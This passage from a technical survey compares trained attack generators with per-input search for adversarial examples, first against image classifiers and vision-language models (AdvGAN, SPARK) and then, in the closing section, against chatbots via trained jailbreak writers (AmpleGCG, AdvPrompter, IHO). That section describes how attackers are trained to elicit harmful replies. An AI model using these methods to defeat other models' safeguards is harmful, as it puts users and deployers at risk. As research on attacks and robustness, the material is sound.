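| Convolutional throughout | 66.6 | 82.5 | 91.4 |

As $\beta$ fell, the success rate rose and the altered digits looked less like the originals. Reranking worked as intended, since the original label stayed in second place in more than 90 percent of successful attacks. These rates can't be compared with PGD's because the perturbations had no hard budget.

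The attacks transferred poorly. A generator that succeeded 82.5 percent of the time on the classifier it was trained against succeeded only 7.7 to 28.9 percent of the time on four others. The rate was just 15.7 percent on one that had the same architecture as the original classifier and differed only in its random starting weights.

Baluja and Fischer then trained a generator against three of the classifiers at once. With $\beta$ at 0.005, success rose from 15.7 to 34.7 percent on one of the two classifiers left out of training and from 28.9 to 64.1 percent on the other. Some of this gain may come from larger changes to the images. Each extra classifier adds a fooling term to the loss while the similarity term stays the same, so similarity probably had less relative weight. Success on the original classifier also rose, from 82.5 to 93.6 percent, which would be odd if the generator had to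 fool two more classifiers under the same limit on image changes.

### Where the variety came from

For larger images, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, which classifies ImageNet photos into 1,000 categories. They trained 20 generators, one for each combination of five designs (three autoencoding and two perturbing) and four target labels (binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra).

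Baluja and Fischer base their claim of exceptional diversity on a display of successful attacks from these generators. In one, the lines on the tarmac around a space shuttle became darker and more irregular, a little like a zebra's stripes. In another, a few orange specks on a dog's face were enough to make the classifier label the image a volcano. They contrast these with earlier attacks, which tended to add similar-looking noise to every image. They chose the pictures at random from the successful attacks, but these came from several generator designs and all four target labels, and they gave no numerical measure of variety. The display therefore shows that different generators produce different-looking attacks, but not that a single generator does.

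Both perturbing designs learned to "mostly ignore the input" and added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, usually along an edge or in a corner. One network put a faint soccer ball in the lower left of every picture. The pattern varied widely from one network to another. The autoencoding networks, by contrast, altered each image differently.

A shared pattern can still be a fairly strong attack. One perturbing network caused 85.6 percent of the test photographs to be classified as zebras. Both perturbing designs failed almost completely on the volcano label, but on the other labels they succeeded 43.2 to 85.6 percent of the time. The autoencoding networks succeeded 56.6 to 92.1 percent of the time and had no near-total failures.

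### Sliding toward one shared perturbation

A generator that ignores its input has become the weakest of the three attackers compared earlier, the one who applies a single change to everything. Training can push it there because a shared pattern is the easiest thing to learn. Suppose the generator's output is $b + s(x)$, where $b$ is the same for every image and $s(x)$ depends on the image. If $h(x)$ is the gradient of the target's loss for image $x$, the gradient for the shared part is

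$$\nabla_b\, \mathbb{E}\big[L\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\big].$$

This average keeps what the images' gradients have in common and cancels out their differences. Every batch therefore pushes the shared pattern in the same direction, while $s(x)$ has to learn which change each image needs. Once the shared pattern works on most images, learning image-specific changes may add little.

The cost of stopping there depends on how much the images agree. When the loss is linear and each pixel may change by $\epsilon$, the best shared pattern and a perfect search raise the average loss by

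$$\epsilon \sum_i \big|\mathbb{E}[h_i(x)]\big| \quad \text{and} \quad \epsilon \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[|h_i(x)|\big].$$

If every pixel's gradient has the same size on all images and points the same way on 80 percent of them, the shared pattern gets 60 percent of the possible gain.

The design of the network also matters. One of the ImageNet architectures collapsed when Baluja and Fischer trained it to perturb images but not when they trained it to redraw them, so a lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation. An autoencoding network must use its input to reproduce the photograph, whereas a perturbing network can output a constant and still get a recognizable picture because the photograph is added afterwards. Baluja and Fischer suspect that the network with the soccer ball was especially prone to collapse because its final layer had a separate weight for every pixel, which let it store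 a picture directly. They also suggest that a pattern in the corner changes the target's other probabilities less, which the reranking term rewards. Training lasted only 6,400 steps, or a tenth of one pass through the training images, which may have been too short for the network to learn anything more specific.

A hard limit on perturbation size doesn't prevent the problem. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained a generator and scaled down any output that exceeded the limit. They made one version that produces a universal perturbation from a fixed random pattern and another that produces a separate perturbation for each image. They report that, in untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, the image-dependent version converged to simple patterns that worked on most images, though the patterns also contained features of the input. The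 table gives the percentage of images on which the classifier's answer changed, with a limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Target | One perturbation for all images | A perturbation for each image |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7 | 80.8 |
| VGG-19 | 80.1 | 84.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 82.7 | 98.3 |

On VGG-16, the image-dependent generator did slightly worse than a fixed, universal perturbation, although in principle it could have produced that same perturbation for every image. Either training fell short, or this kind of convolutional network has trouble producing the same output for different inputs. Adapting to the image helped much more in targeted attacks. On Inception-v3, averaged over ten randomly chosen target labels, the universal perturbation succeeded 52.0 percent of the time and the image-dependent one 89.1 percent. A single perturbation can often push many images away from their correct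 labels, but pushing them all to the same wrong label is harder.

Later researchers treated collapse as a flaw in the training objective and added a term to counteract it. *NAG* generates universal perturbations from random numbers, and without such a term every random input could produce the same perturbation. According to the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), NAG's training compares images carrying different perturbations and rewards the generator when the target's internal features for them are far apart. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) uses a diversity term for the same purpose. With ten perturbations from one of its generators, 95 percent of the target's answers were spread over 212 of the 1,000 labels.

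### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a third network to the generator and the target. This discriminator learns to tell altered images from real ones, and the generator trains to fool both it and the target. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which use the same contest to produce realistic pictures, so Xiao and colleagues named their method AdvGAN. The generator minimizes

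$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fool}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \|g_\phi(x)\|_2 - c)\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fool}}$ falls as the target model's prediction moves toward the wrong label, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ falls as the discriminator classifies altered images as real. The last term is a hinge that stays at zero until the total size of the change exceeds $c$ and then grows steadily. Xiao and colleagues also capped the change to each pixel at 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST and at 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10.

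Xiao and colleagues tested how much each part contributed on MNIST. With a plain penalty on perturbation size, similar to Baluja and Fischer's, the attack succeeded 86.2 percent of the time. Replacing the penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1 percent, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3 percent. The hinge probably helps because a plain penalty discourages even changes that the budget allows. The discriminator's contribution is more surprising. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their attacks may succeed more often because they look more like real images, but an extra requirement can't raise the best success rate possible within a budget. The discriminator must have improved training or helped the generator work better on new images.

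The altered images looked real. Xiao and colleagues attacked 100 larger photographs, allowing only small changes, and succeeded on all of them. They then showed online workers each altered image beside its original. The workers picked the altered version as more realistic 49.4 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

AdvGAN produced 1,000 attacks in under 0.01 seconds, while a one-step gradient attack took 0.06 seconds and a slow optimizer took over three hours. These times exclude the generator's training. AdvGAN's speed advantage over PGD is also smaller than its advantage over the slow optimizer. A 100-step PGD run does about 100 times the work of the one-step attack, so it would take roughly six seconds.

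AdvGAN also changed how generators are trained against targets whose weights are secret. Xiao and colleagues trained a local copy to imitate the target's outputs, then trained the generator against the copy. When they trained the copy only once, on ordinary images, the attack succeeded on just 10.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images against one target. The copy had not learned how the target responds to adversarial images. Success rose to 78.5 percent when they alternated between updating the copy with the target's outputs on the generator's latest images and training the generator again. This method needs many more queries to the target than training against several models and relying on transfer.

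Xiao and colleagues made the attacks on an undefended classifier and then tried them on versions trained to resist attack. AdvGAN beat the one-step attack and the slow optimizer in nearly every case, but it succeeded only 5.6 to 18.7 percent of the time on MNIST and 13.9 to 29.5 percent on CIFAR-10. These rates measure only transfer from an undefended model to a defended one, and a search run directly on the defended model would be a much harder standard.

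### The MNIST challenge

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, set up a contest that comes closer to that standard. They trained a digit classifier on PGD attacks until it resisted them, then invited others to break it. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.3 and were scored by the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 altered test images, with lower accuracy indicating a stronger attack. Without an attack, a classifier trained in the same way gets 98.8 percent right.

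There were two such classifiers, one public and one whose weights stayed secret until October 2017. Xiao and colleagues reported that AdvGAN reduced the public classifier's accuracy to 88.93 percent, while PGD reduced it to 93.66 percent. They don't say how many steps or restarts their PGD used, and both can greatly affect the result. On the classifier in their own paper, Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 93.2 percent with 40 steps and one start to 89.3 percent with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Xiao and colleagues' PGD was about as strong as the weaker of these settings.

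The most thorough PGD results are for the secret classifier, so comparing them fairly with results for the public one requires knowing whether the two are similarly hard to attack. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) reports that an improved version of PGD, with 50 restarts, reduced accuracy to 88.7 percent on the public classifier and 88.79 percent on the secret one, so the two seem about equally hard to attack. The table gives the accuracy that remained after each white-box attack.

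| Attack | Public classifier | Secret classifier |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 93.66 | 92.52 |
| PGD, 50 restarts | not reported | 89.62 |
| AdvGAN | 88.93 | not reported |
| Improved PGD, 50 restarts | 88.7 | 88.79 |
| Best attack on the leaderboard, 2021 | not reported | 88.00 |

AdvGAN was clearly stronger than a single run of PGD. Its 0.7-point lead over PGD with 50 restarts is too small to mean much, because the two results come from separately trained classifiers. The best per-input searches were as strong as AdvGAN or slightly stronger. Neither approach came close to breaking the classifier, which still got at least 88 percent right.

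AdvGAN's 88.93 percent is an impressive result for a generator if it made only one attack per image. PGD with fifty restarts of 100 steps takes 5,000 forward and backward passes per image, and it can check every result against the target and keep the best. But Xiao and colleagues don't report how many attempts AdvGAN made. Their paper concentrates on targeted attacks, and trying a generator for each of the nine wrong digits would give it nine attempts per image.

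AdvGAN also led the contest's black-box leaderboard, where it reduced the secret classifier's accuracy to 92.76 percent, nearly matching one white-box run of PGD. The next-best attack, which ran PGD on three separately trained copies of the classifier, reduced accuracy to 93.54 percent. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018) presents a generator that fooled the classifier more often than PGD did, but the results aren't comparable because this generator has no way to limit the size of its changes.

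This classifier may be an unusually good case for a generator, because single searches often fail on it. Restarts lowered its accuracy by about three points, so one run of PGD misses some successful perturbations that a generator could find. Zheng and colleagues' method suggests that gradients from other images could help. At each step, it takes an image's own gradient and adds a weighted average of the gradients of similar images in the same batch, along with a term that pushes the images apart. One run of this method left an accuracy of about 90.5 percent, compared with 92.5 percent for one run of PGD. Other images evidently contain useful information about where to search, and Amos suggested that an amortized optimizer might have the advantage of using such information.

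The advantage almost disappeared on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues attacked a classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD. In one run each, their method reduced its accuracy to 44.98 percent and PGD reduced it to 45.09 percent. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the photographs are too complex and too sparsely sampled for one test image to be useful in attacking another. It would probably be harder for a generator to beat PGD on CIFAR-10 too, but Xiao and colleagues didn't attack a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier directly.

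### Later generators

Most later studies compared their generators with other generators or with one-step attacks. *GAP++* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), for example, replaced the separate generators that earlier designs needed for each target label with a single generator that takes the label as an extra input. It attacked as well as the separate generators or slightly better. In untargeted attacks on three CIFAR-10 classifiers at the smallest budget, it reduced accuracy to between 33.7 and 44.3 percent, compared with 41.4 to 47.5 percent for Poursaeed and colleagues' generator. Mao and colleagues left out iterative attacks, saying that they are slow and make many queries. That is reasonable for a study of fast attacks, but it means the results can't show how the generator compares with PGD.

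Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019), in *AdvGAN++*, fed the generator the target's internal features for an image instead of the image. The success rate against undefended classifiers rose from 94.7 to 97.2 percent for one CIFAR-10 network and by less than a percentage point for two other networks. The features are computed from the image, so they add no information about it, though they may make the right change easier to learn. Baluja and Fischer had tried adding such features as an extra input, and their success rates hardly changed. Using the features also requires running part of the target for every new image, so the attack no longer works without access to the target. Mangla and colleagues did not compare their method with PGD either.

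Competitions have compared the two approaches directly on transfer. In a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, entrants had to fool defences they could not inspect. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes the winner of both attack tracks, a per-input search that ran ten steps against eight known models in the untargeted track. It carried part of each step's direction into the next, which makes a search less likely to settle on a change that works only on the known models. According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), a generator in the style of Baluja and Fischer's came fourth in the untargeted track. This is a respectable result, since the generator did no optimization on the test images and most entrants used iterative search.

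Later comparisons of targeted transfer are also close. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compares an improved iterative attack with TTP, a generator from 2021, by attacking one ImageNet classifier and testing the results on another. With a budget of 16, the two did equally well. With a budget of 8, the iterative attack succeeded 44.8 percent of the time and the generator 38.6 percent. A generator's imprecise changes may matter less with a larger budget, just as doubling the budget made up for wrong guesses in the earlier example.

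TTP also needs a separate generator for each target label and each model it trains against. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) compares the methods on only ten labels, because a full test with four source models and 1,000 labels would take 4,000 generators. An attacker with a few images and many different labels would therefore do better to optimize a new perturbation for each image.

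## Adding optimization steps to a generated attack

A generator produces an attack in one pass, even when a little more optimization would have made the attack succeed. An attacker can add optimization by using the generator's output as a starting point for PGD, by replacing PGD's fixed update rule with a learned one, or by running the generator several times so that each pass revises the previous output. The most detailed evidence comes from SPARK, a generator released in November 2026. SPARK alone did worse than a 300-step search, especially on unfamiliar images, but starting the same search from SPARK's output made it stronger, and the benefit remained after 600 steps.

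### Three ways to restore per-input work

With a learned starting point, a generator supplies the first perturbation and PGD does the rest:

$$\delta^0 = g_\phi(x), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_t)\big),$$

where $\nabla_t$ is the gradient of the attack loss at step $t$ and $\Pi$ keeps the change within the budget. With a learned update rule, a small network $m_\phi$ reads the gradient and decides how to move:

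$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta^t + \alpha\, m_\phi(\nabla_t, h_t)\big).$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's memory of earlier steps. With repeated passes, the generator receives its own previous answer as an extra input:

$$\delta^{k+1} = g_\phi(x, \delta^k).$$

Under Amos's definitions, learned update rules and PGD from a learned starting point are both semi-amortized, because they evaluate the loss or its gradient on the image being attacked. Repeated passes alone are still fully amortized, because the network receives its previous output but no information about how well that output worked.

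### Earlier starting points and update rules

Researchers first used learned starting points to speed up adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images to make it resistant to attacks. Running PGD on every training image is slow, while a one-step attack is fast but can leave the classifier with almost no resistance to stronger attacks. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a small generator to supply a starting point for the one-step attack. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 48.5 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, and took 83 minutes to train. A classifier trained on ten-step PGD kept 48.7 percent and took 265 minutes. The generator needed the signs of the classifier's gradient as well as the image. When it received only the image, the classifier's accuracy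 under AutoAttack fell to zero by the end of training.

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, had already tried a learned update rule. The rule has only 120 weights because it applies the same small calculation to each pixel separately. On a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, ten steps of the learned rule reduced accuracy to 41.07 percent, compared with 42.32 percent for ten steps of PGD. The learned rule reached 40.70 percent in 40 steps, although it was trained only on ten-step runs, while PGD took 100 steps to reach 40.75 percent.

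In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) compared a learned rule with PGD and with a generator like Baluja and Fischer's. They attacked four hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers directly, with a budget of 8, a kind of test missing from the early studies of generators. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier still labeled correctly.

| Classifier | Generator | PGD, 20 steps | Learned rule, 20 steps | Learned rule, 100 steps and 20 restarts |
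|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 59.42 | 58.73 | 58.57 | 57.11 |
| Pre-training | 57.40 | 56.77 | 56.63 | 54.82 |
| Overfitting | 54.95 | 54.27 | 54.13 | 53.38 |
| FastAT | 47.58 | 46.69 | 46.54 | 43.29 |

The generator came within a percentage point of 20-step PGD on every classifier, but fell 1.6 to 4.3 points short of the strongest attack in the table. The second comparison gives a better estimate of the generator's amortization gap, because 20-step PGD also misses some successful attacks.

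The learned update rule added little. The strongest attack combined it with a method of choosing starting points that spreads out the target's outputs, and the same attack with an ordinary update rule came within about 0.2 points. Better starting points and more restarts seem to matter more than a better update rule.

Learned rules carry over well to new data. Yang and colleagues trained one rule on four CIFAR-10 classifiers and used it unchanged on classifiers for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where it matched or slightly outperformed AutoAttack. A learned rule gets information about each image from the gradient, so unlike a generator, it doesn't have to store in its weights what works on a particular kind of image.

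### How SPARK works

*Beyond Random Starts* introduced SPARK, an attack on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text. The attacker slightly alters a source image so that the model describes it as if it were a chosen target image. For example, if the source shows a dog and the target shows a volcano, the attack succeeds when the model captions the altered dog image as a volcano. Each pixel may change by up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

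SPARK relies on transfer, so it never uses the weights of the models it will attack. It trains against three freely available image encoders instead. An encoder turns an image into features, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for images with similar content. If $x_s$ is the source, $x_t$ the target and $E_i$ an encoder, the attacker wants to maximize

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathrm{sim}\big(E_i(x_s+\delta),\, E_i(x_t)\big).$$

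The main per-input competitor is PRAFAttack, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) designed for the same task in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. It takes 300 gradient steps for each pair of images, aiming first at a coarse version of the target image, with only 56 by 56 distinct blocks, and later at finer versions. Wang and colleagues explain that a search aimed at the sharp image from the start tends to get trapped in fine details that matter only to the particular encoders used.

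SPARK replaces these gradient steps with repeated passes of one network, $G_\phi$. The network receives the source image, the encoders' features for the target image ($z_t$), the current perturbation and the number of the pass. It stores the perturbation as a set of unrestricted numbers $h$, and each pass adds a correction:

$$h^{k+1} = h^k + G_\phi\big(x_s, z_t, \tanh(h^k), k\big), \qquad \delta^{k+1} = \epsilon \tanh(h^{k+1}).$$

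The function $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between $-1$ and $1$, so the perturbation can't exceed the budget. The first pass starts from random noise. The standard version makes four passes with the same 9.8 million weights.

The researchers trained SPARK on 50,400 pairs of photographs from 800 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. After every pass, they fed a random crop of the altered image to the encoders and compared its features with the target's. The training loss averages the result over all $K$ passes:

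$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(-S_{\text{global}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{CLS}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{patch}}\big)_k.$$

$S_{\text{global}}$ is the average similarity of the encoders' final features. The other two terms measure how far apart the images are in the encoders' middle layers. $L_{\text{CLS}}$ compares summaries of the whole image, and $L_{\text{patch}}$ compares small patches, counting only the 60 percent that match best, because we can't expect two unrelated photographs to match everywhere. SPARK borrows this loss from PRAFAttack. During training, gradients pass back through the encoders to the generator. After training, SPARK computes no gradients and runs the encoders only once, on the target image.

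### How far SPARK falls short of a full search

The researchers tested both attacks on six open vision-language models. Each model wrote a caption for the altured image and another for the target image. A language model then scored the captions' similarity from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The tests used three sets of 1,000 image pairs. The first set used new photographs from the training categories, the second used photographs from the 200 ImageNet categories left out of training, and the third used photographs from ObjectNet, a separate collection, excluding the training categories. PRAFAttack used the same three encoders as SPARK. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

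| Attack | Familiar classes | New classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK, one pass | 42.2 | 31.6 | 14.2 |
| SPARK, four passes | 53.4 | 40.8 | 19.9 |
| SPARK, six passes | 54.9 | 42.8 | 20.7 |
| PRAFAttack, 300 steps | 61.6 | 58.8 | 43.0 |

Six-pass SPARK was 6.7 points behind PRAFAttack on familiar classes, 16.0 behind on new classes and 22.3 behind on ObjectNet. Some of SPARK's decline reflects harder images. PRAFAttack doesn't train on any images, so its own decline roughly shows how much harder they are. From familiar to new classes, PRAFAttack lost 2.8 points and SPARK lost 12.1. Most of SPARK's decline therefore seems to come from failure on new inputs, one of the four parts of the amortization gap.

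These figures don't measure the amortization gap directly, because that gap is a shortfall in the loss the attack optimizes, which here depends on the three encoders, while the success rates come from other models. A lower loss can come with worse transfer. When the researchers gave each of SPARK's four passes separate weights, for 39.1 million in all, the loss was lower than the standard version's on both the training and validation pairs, but the success rate on familiar classes was also lower, at 50.8 percent compared with 53.4. The extra weights may have fitted peculiarities of the three encoders that other models don't share. PRAFAttack's 300 steps could overfit in the same way, in which case SPARK's gap in the loss would be larger than its 6.7-point shortfall in success rate implies.

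SPARK did no worse relative to the PRAFAttack search when the budget was smaller. Another four-pass version, trained with a budget of 8, succeeded on 22.1 percent of familiar-class pairs, compared with 22.5 percent for PRAFAttack. On ObjectNet, its success rate was less than half of PRAFAttack's at both budgets, 8 and 16. TTP did worse relative to search at a budget of 8, but SPARK's results show that not every generator does. The generator does have to be trained for the budget it will use. When the researchers halved perturbations made for a budget of 16, only 2.6 percent succeeded.

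An older generator did far worse in the same SPARK tests, succeeding 0.4 percent of the time on familiar classes and 1.2 percent on ObjectNet. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained this network, which takes only the target image and returns a perturbation meant to work on any source image. They trained it for 520,000 steps of 1,800 images each on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images.

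AnyAttack's lack of information about the source image probably contributed, because a change that makes a model describe one photograph as a volcano may have no effect on another. The comparison doesn't isolate this factor, since the two generators also differ in their encoders, training losses and architectures. Scoring also matters. Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of 31 percent on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38 percent on GPT-4o mini, but they asked those models whether a text was relevant to the altered image and counted "partially relevant" as a success. That standard is much easier to meet than getting a model to write a caption that describes the target.

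### What repeated passes add

Going from one pass to six raised SPARK's success rate on familiar classes from 42.2 to 54.9 percent. More passes use more computation, so the researchers also built a single-pass network with twice the channel width, which uses almost the same amount of computation as four passes of the standard network. The wider network succeeded 43.7 percent of the time, only 1.5 points more than a single pass of the standard network. Four passes of the standard network succeeded 53.4 percent of the time, a gain of 11.2 points.

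The loop probably helps because each pass can correct the last one based on how the altered pixels fit together, while a single pass has to produce the whole perturbation at once. Coordination across the image seems to matter a good deal. When the researchers removed the part of the network that lets distant regions exchange information, the success rate of a single pass fell from 42.2 to 31.2 percent.

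SPARK trains on its own intermediate perturbations, so it learns to repair the kinds of mistakes it makes. Applying the loss after every pass instead of only the last also helps a little, raising the success rate from 52.2 to 53.4 percent with four passes and from 52.5 to 54.9 percent with six.

Looping soon stops producing gains. Running a SPARK generator trained with four passes for up to 24 raised its success rate on familiar classes from 53.2 percent to at most 54.4 percent. PRAFAttack kept improving over a much longer run, from 61.6 percent at 300 steps to 66.8 percent at 600. Each PRAFAttack step uses new information from the encoders about the image, while SPARK's later passes use only the generator's weights and the previous output.

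### SPARK as a starting point

To combine the two methods, the researchers started PRAFAttack from SPARK's output after four passes instead of from random noise. They changed nothing else in PRAFAttack, and they had trained SPARK only to produce finished attacks. On familiar classes, 50 gradient steps from SPARK's output succeeded 63.4 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for 300 steps from random noise. With 300 steps from SPARK's output, the success rate was 69.0 percent. With 600 steps, it was 70.2 percent from SPARK's output and 66.8 percent from random noise.

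A generated perturbation can be a useful starting point for optimization even when it makes a poor attack by itself. On ObjectNet, SPARK alone succeeded only 19.9 percent of the time, but starting PRAFAttack from SPARK's perturbations raised its success rate at 300 steps from 43.0 to 52.0 percent, a bigger gain than on familiar classes. Many of those perturbations must have moved the image in a helpful direction, but not far enough to change the caption.

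The same generator also improved a stronger version of PRAFAttack that uses five encoders, though SPARK had trained with only three. Against the commercial models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the average success rate on familiar classes rose from 48.8 to 53.2 percent. On the six open models it rose from 72.6 to 76.2 percent. Under a more lenient judge, the generator still raised the open-model rate, from 82.4 to 85.3 percent, but the gain was 2.9 points instead of 3.7.

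*PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement for defence, altering photographs so that vision-language models are less likely to mention a person's age, race or other physical traits. A small generator produces a change to each photograph, and a form of PGD then refines that change.

The reason SPARK's start still helps after 600 steps is less obvious, because by then a search has had plenty of time to move away from where it began. Across all three test sets, the average advantage shrank from 8.1 points at 300 steps to 3.1 at 600. All six open models still showed a gain at 600 steps, but two of the gains were small enough to be due to chance. The random start may still be catching up, since PRAFAttack's success rate keeps rising even after 1,000 steps. Distance alone can't explain the delay, because with a step size of 1, a pixel that keeps moving in one direction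 can cross its whole permitted range in 32 steps.

The two searches may instead end at different peaks. A search from a random start can stop at a low peak near the original image, and training on many pairs may have led SPARK to start beyond that peak. SPARK's advantage would then shrink with more steps but never disappear.

Another possibility is that SPARK leads to peaks of about the same height that transfer better. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) found that attacks transfer better from broad, flat peaks, where small changes to the image barely affect the loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) explains that an attack on a sharp peak tends to overfit the model it was made on. SPARK has to work on thousands of image pairs with one set of weights, which may push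 it towards broad changes and away from the fine, encoder-specific details where, according to Wang and colleagues, searches get trapped.

Comparing the final losses on the three encoders would help to separate these explanations. If the search from SPARK's start ends with a better loss than the search from a random start, it has found a higher peak or is improving faster. If the losses are equal and only the transfer rates differ, the shape of the peak is more likely the cause.

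### When training pays for itself

A generator saves computation only after enough attacks to repay its training. The break-even number of images is $N^* = T/(s-g)$, where $T$ is the computation for training, $s$ for each search and $g$ for each generated attack. For SPARK, all three quantities are known. A PRAFAttack search takes 57.0 TFLOPs per image, where one TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations. Four-pass SPARK takes 0.373. Each training example takes about 1.57 TFLOPs, because the error signal has to pass back through both the generator and the encoders. Training used 8.192 million examples, counting repeats, and the measured total was 13.1 million TFLOPs. Therefore

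$$N^* = \frac{13{,}100{,}000}{57.0-0.373} \approx 231{,}000 \text{ images}.$$

For an attacker with 1,000 images, training SPARK would take about 230 times as much computation as running a PRAFAttack search on each image. With a million images, SPARK would take less than a quarter of the computation that searching would. The computation used to train SPARK would also have been enough to run a full PRAFAttack search on each of the 50,400 training pairs more than four times.

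The break-even figure of 231,000 images is too favorable to SPARK because it is based on attacks of different strength. Four-pass SPARK succeeds 53.4 percent of the time on familiar classes, compared with 61.6 percent for the full search. A fairer calculation uses SPARK's start followed by 50 gradient steps, which does slightly better than the full search. Those 50 steps take a sixth of 57.0 TFLOPs, or 9.5 TFLOPs, so the saving per image is 47.1 TFLOPs and the break-even point rises to about 278,000 images.

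The generator breaks even after fewer images when each search needs more computation. With five encoders, a 300-step search takes 893.3 TFLOPs. *Beyond Random Starts* reports that 100 steps from SPARK's start do about as well, which saves 595 TFLOPs per image and lowers the break-even point to about 22,000 images. This assumes the attacker reuses the generator trained with three encoders, as the researchers did. Training a new one against all five would take more computation and raise the break-even point.

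## Language models trained to write attacks compared with search on each prompt

A thorough search usually matches or beats an attack generator on images, but the generator often wins on text, where the search gap can be very large. In a 2026 test that gave every method 512 tries per request, a trained attacker called IHO beat the search method GCG by a modest margin on an undefended chatbot and by a wide margin on a defended one, where GCG never succeeded.

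### How a language model can store a search

A language model trained to write attacks outputs discrete tokens. Gradients can't pass back through these tokens as they do through a generated image, so the attacker has to be trained another way.

The simplest way is imitation. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, ran GCG separately on 445 harmful requests and kept every suffix it tried, not just the final one. They then trained a copy of the language model Llama-2-7B on the suffixes that had worked:

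$$\max_\phi \sum_{(x,s)} \log p_\phi(s \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is a request, $s$ is a successful suffix for it, and $p_\phi$ is the probability that the attacker writes that suffix. According to *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), the training data included 200 successful suffixes for each request. This training is regression-based in Amos's sense, but it doesn't have the averaging problem.

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, alternated between searching and training. Amos was one of the authors, and they describe the method as amortized optimization. For each request, a search builds a suffix one token at a time. The attacker proposes 48 likely tokens for the next position, the target scores each one, and the search continues from a few of the best. The attacker then trains on the finished suffix $s_x$:

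$$s_x \approx \arg\min_s \big[\ell(x,s) - \lambda \log p_\phi(s \mid x)\big], \qquad \max_\phi \sum_x \log p_\phi(s_x \mid x).$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the target is likely to begin complying and the suffix is readable. The term with $\lambda$ favours suffixes to which the attacker already assigns high probability, which makes them easier to learn. As the attacker improves, it proposes better tokens, so later searches find better suffixes to train it on. The search uses the target's token probabilities but not its gradients. Paulus and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but it didn't produce an effective attacker.

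Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, did no attack training at all. Most chatbots write from left to right, so they can easily produce a reply to a given prompt but not a prompt for a given reply. A diffusion language model instead starts with masked tokens and fills them in over many steps, using the text on both sides. Lüdke and colleagues fixed the reply they wanted, $y^*$, and had the model fill in the prompt $a$ before it. The model then samples prompts from

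$$p(a \mid y^*) = \frac{p(a, y^*)}{p(y^*)},$$

so it favours prompts that tend to come before such a reply in ordinary text. Pretraining has already done the amortized work. Many tries can make up for a low success rate: if each sampled prompt has a 0.1 percent chance of working, 512 tries succeed 40 percent of the time and 2,000 tries succeed 86 percent of the time.

Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) introduced, starts with a diffusion model of this kind and trains it on ranked attempts. In each round, the attacker writes about 256 prompts for each of 60 requests, the target replies, and a judge scores every reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. For each request, IHO pairs the best 3 percent of prompts with the worst 3 percent, leaving out any of the best that score below 0.35. It then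 minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\phi(a^+)}{p_0(a^+)} - \log\frac{p_\phi(a^-)}{p_0(a^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $a^+$ is the better prompt, $a^-$ is the worse one, $p_0$ is the probability under the original model, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as training makes the better prompt more likely and the worse one less likely, compared with the original model. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training discourages the attacker from moving away from that model. The improved attacker then writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats up to six times.

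| Method | What the attacker learns from | Access to the target during training |
|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | Successful suffixes from GCG | Weights and gradients |
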